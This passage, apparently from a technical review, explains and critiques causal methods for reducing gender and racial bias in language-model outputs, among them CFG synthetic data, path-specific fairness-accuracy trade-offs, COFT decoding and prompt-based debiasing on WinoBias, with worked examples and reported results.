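The models' own associations can still affect any detail that the table doesn't specify. In a published sample from a run with all effects on salary removed, CFG describes Martha, who is in her sixties or early seventies, has some college education, works part-time and earns less than $25,000. Those facts came from the sampled record, but the model added that she works as a library assistant and enjoys gardening. If it gives such jobs mostly to women and makes men with otherwise identical records technicians,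 none of the published measurements would detect it. Okanović and colleagues say that reducing the measured effects does not guarantee stories free of stereotypes.

One could add occupation to the table, since census surveys record it, but no survey covers every detail of a story. CFG also needs data that represent the right population.

The causal graph is another possible source of error. The researchers asked five models to propose graphs for twelve fairness problems, listing each problem's variables in five different orders. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts, and the best open-weight model matched it in 36. The researchers wrote ten of the twelve reference graphs themselves, so a graph that differs from the reference may still be correct.

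For the American Community Survey, for example, the reference has working hours affecting the type of employer, while Astra reversed the arrow. Both directions are plausible, but with Astra's, an analyst who exempts working hours would also have to exempt employer type to meet the condition for estimation.

### The accuracy cost of each path

CFG's tests don't measure any loss of accuracy because an invented applicant has no correct salary. Removing the usual pay gap may make the applicants less realistic, so a service tested on them could behave differently with real applicants. For ordinary prediction, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures how much accuracy a predictor loses when it drops each kind of effect.

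A linear example similar to the one in that paper shows why the cost can differ so much between paths. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let e be random variation with a variance of 1, and let

M = A + e

Y = 2A + 2M + noise

The direct and indirect effects of A on Y are both 2, so removing either one cuts the gap between the groups from 4 to 2. The table shows how much each removal adds to the mean squared error of the best linear predictor.

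| | Removed first | Removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Indirect effect | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The increase in prediction error from removing each path depends on the order in which the paths are removed, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders. On average, removing the indirect effect increases the error three times as much for the same reduction in the gap. To stop A from acting through M, a linear predictor has to ignore M, including the differences in M between people of the same group.

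The insurer's formula from the first example, 10(X − 2A), keeps such differences and is counterfactually fair. But its direct effect of −20 and indirect effect of +20 cancel, while *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* requires each effect to be zero separately. Some of the large loss of accuracy from removing indirect effects therefore comes from this stricter definition.

On 2018 census data about government employees' salaries, with gender as the attribute, removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost.

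The results for COMPAS, with race as the attribute, were different. Removing the indirect effect lowered the area under the ROC curve by about 12% and narrowed the gap between groups by 5%. Removing the spurious effect lowered the area by 6% and narrowed the gap by 3%, so slightly less area was lost for the same narrowing. Removing the direct effect changed little. On data about credit-card defaults, with gender as the attribute, removing the indirect effect lowered the area by 5% and narrowed the gap by 1.5%. The direct and spurious effects were already close to zero, so removing them didn't clearly change either measure.

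Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness is defined causally. This is largely because predictors are scored against labels that contain the unwanted effect. The size of the accuracy loss is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one. An employer who wants to keep a path can compare how much accuracy would fall if it were removed with how much the gap would shrink.

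### COFT: blending in a masked copy of the prompt

CFG leaves the language model's own reasoning alone. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, intervene while the model writes, and they need neither survey data nor a causal graph. Their method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which placeholders replace the sensitive words. At each step it blends the two sets of scores for the next token:

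ẑ = (1 − λ)z + λz̃

Here z comes from the original prompt, z̃ from the masked copy, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the log-odds of "nurse" over "doctor" are 2 when the prompt mentions a woman and 0 when the word is masked. With λ = 0.6, the value chosen in one of the paper's experiments, the blended log-odds are 0.8. The probability of "nurse" falls from 0.88 to 0.69. With the masked prompt alone, it would be 0.50.

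COFT then discards every token whose probability is below a threshold in either the blended or the masked distribution. It sets the threshold on separate texts so that it keeps the token that came next at least, say, 90% of the time. Fayyazi and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of counterfactual stability, but it limits only how often COFT rejects the right token, not how much bias remains. A filter that let every token through would also meet the 90% requirement.

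The table compares ordinary generation with COFT for two of the six models tested. BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, and the hiring gap is the difference in positive decisions between groups.

| | Llama 2 13B, ordinary | Llama 2 13B, COFT | Mistral 7B, ordinary | Mistral 7B, COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers, BBQ | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Hiring gap | 0.184 | 0.118 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
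| COMPAS gap | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.152 | 0.113 |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (%) | 47.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy, everyday physics (%) | 78.1 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.5 |

COFT had less bias than every other method in the main comparison, and it slowed generation by about 10%. Llama 2's average bias over six datasets was 0.149 with blending alone, 0.171 with the filter alone and 0.129 with both. The paper reports that accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points, but its results include drops of 0.3 and 0.4, which are still small. However, mathematics and physics questions seldom depend on anyone's sex or race, so they hardly test whether masking removes information that an answer needs, and medical questions would be a harder test.

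COFT can't keep a chosen path, because it weakens every influence of the masked words. It also misses anything that reveals the attribute but isn't on the list of sensitive words, such as the name of a women's college. When the model writes a story, both runs continue from the same generated text, so once the story contains "she", the masked run can also infer the applicant's sex. The difference between the two runs then shrinks even if the rest of the story is stereotyped.

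### Restating the question without gender

Many commercial models don't let users change how they choose the next token, so Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, work only with the prompt. In their causal graph, gender can influence a model's decision through text that mentions it openly, or through supposedly neutral facts that the model has learned to associate with it.

They test their prompts on sentences like one where a driver offers a teacher a lift "but she had an accident on the way", and the model has to identify who "she" refers to. Their main method has three steps.

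1. Replace the pronoun with each occupation and ask which is more likely, that the driver had an accident or that the teacher did.
2. Put the model's answer in front of the original question.
3. Add that each occupation is equally likely to be male or female.

The WinoBias test set contains pairs of sentences in which the pronoun either fits or contradicts the stereotype for the correct occupation. The table gives accuracy in percent on the harder sentences, which require knowledge of the world.

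| Model | Fits stereotype, before | Fits stereotype, after | Contradicts it, before | Contradicts it, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79.24 | 73.95 | 43.01 | 73.27 | 36.23 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.03 | 84.67 | 62.96 | 72.73 | 31.07 | 11.94 |
| Claude 2 | 92.13 | 75.17 | 67.57 | 74.08 | 24.56 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4 | 97.96 | 96.74 | 82.50 | 94.57 | 15.47 | 2.17 |

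The gap shrank for every model, but only GPT-4 kept nearly all of its accuracy on the stereotypical sentences. Claude 2 lost 17 points there and gained 6.5 on the others, so its average accuracy fell by about five points. On easier sentences that grammar alone can resolve, its accuracy fell by about 12 points while its gap shrank by less than one. Li and colleagues expect the method to work better with more capable models, because it depends on the model's answer to the neutral question.

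Most of the improvement comes from the neutral question. In a separate breakdown for GPT-4, the model answered the neutral question correctly but got the original wrong for 26.9% of the sentences that contradict a stereotype. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to gender bias. Telling the model only that both occupations were equally likely to be male or female reduced the rate to 25.8%. Giving it only the answer to the neutral question reduced the rate to 5.3%, and giving it both reduced the rate to 1.8%.

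Li and colleagues also prove that the decision is independent of gender if prompts make gender independent of the relevant representations inside the model. Users of a commercial model can't check this condition because they can't observe those representations. The proof also treats the neutral facts and the openly gendered text separately, but even if each is independent of gender, the two together can still reveal it. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

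The approach suits questions whose answer doesn't depend on gender. A request to write about a 40-year-old woman has no gender-neutral answer to copy. The analyst could ask for the education, job and salary first and mention her sex afterwards, but that would also remove the path through education, which the analyst wanted to keep.

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts for a different causal calculation, front-door adjustment, with the model's written chain of thought as the mediator. It estimates how the prompt affects the reasoning and how the reasoning affects the answer, then combines the two. Front-door adjustment requires that the prompt affect the answer only through the written reasoning, which is doubtful if the model can still read the prompt when it answers.
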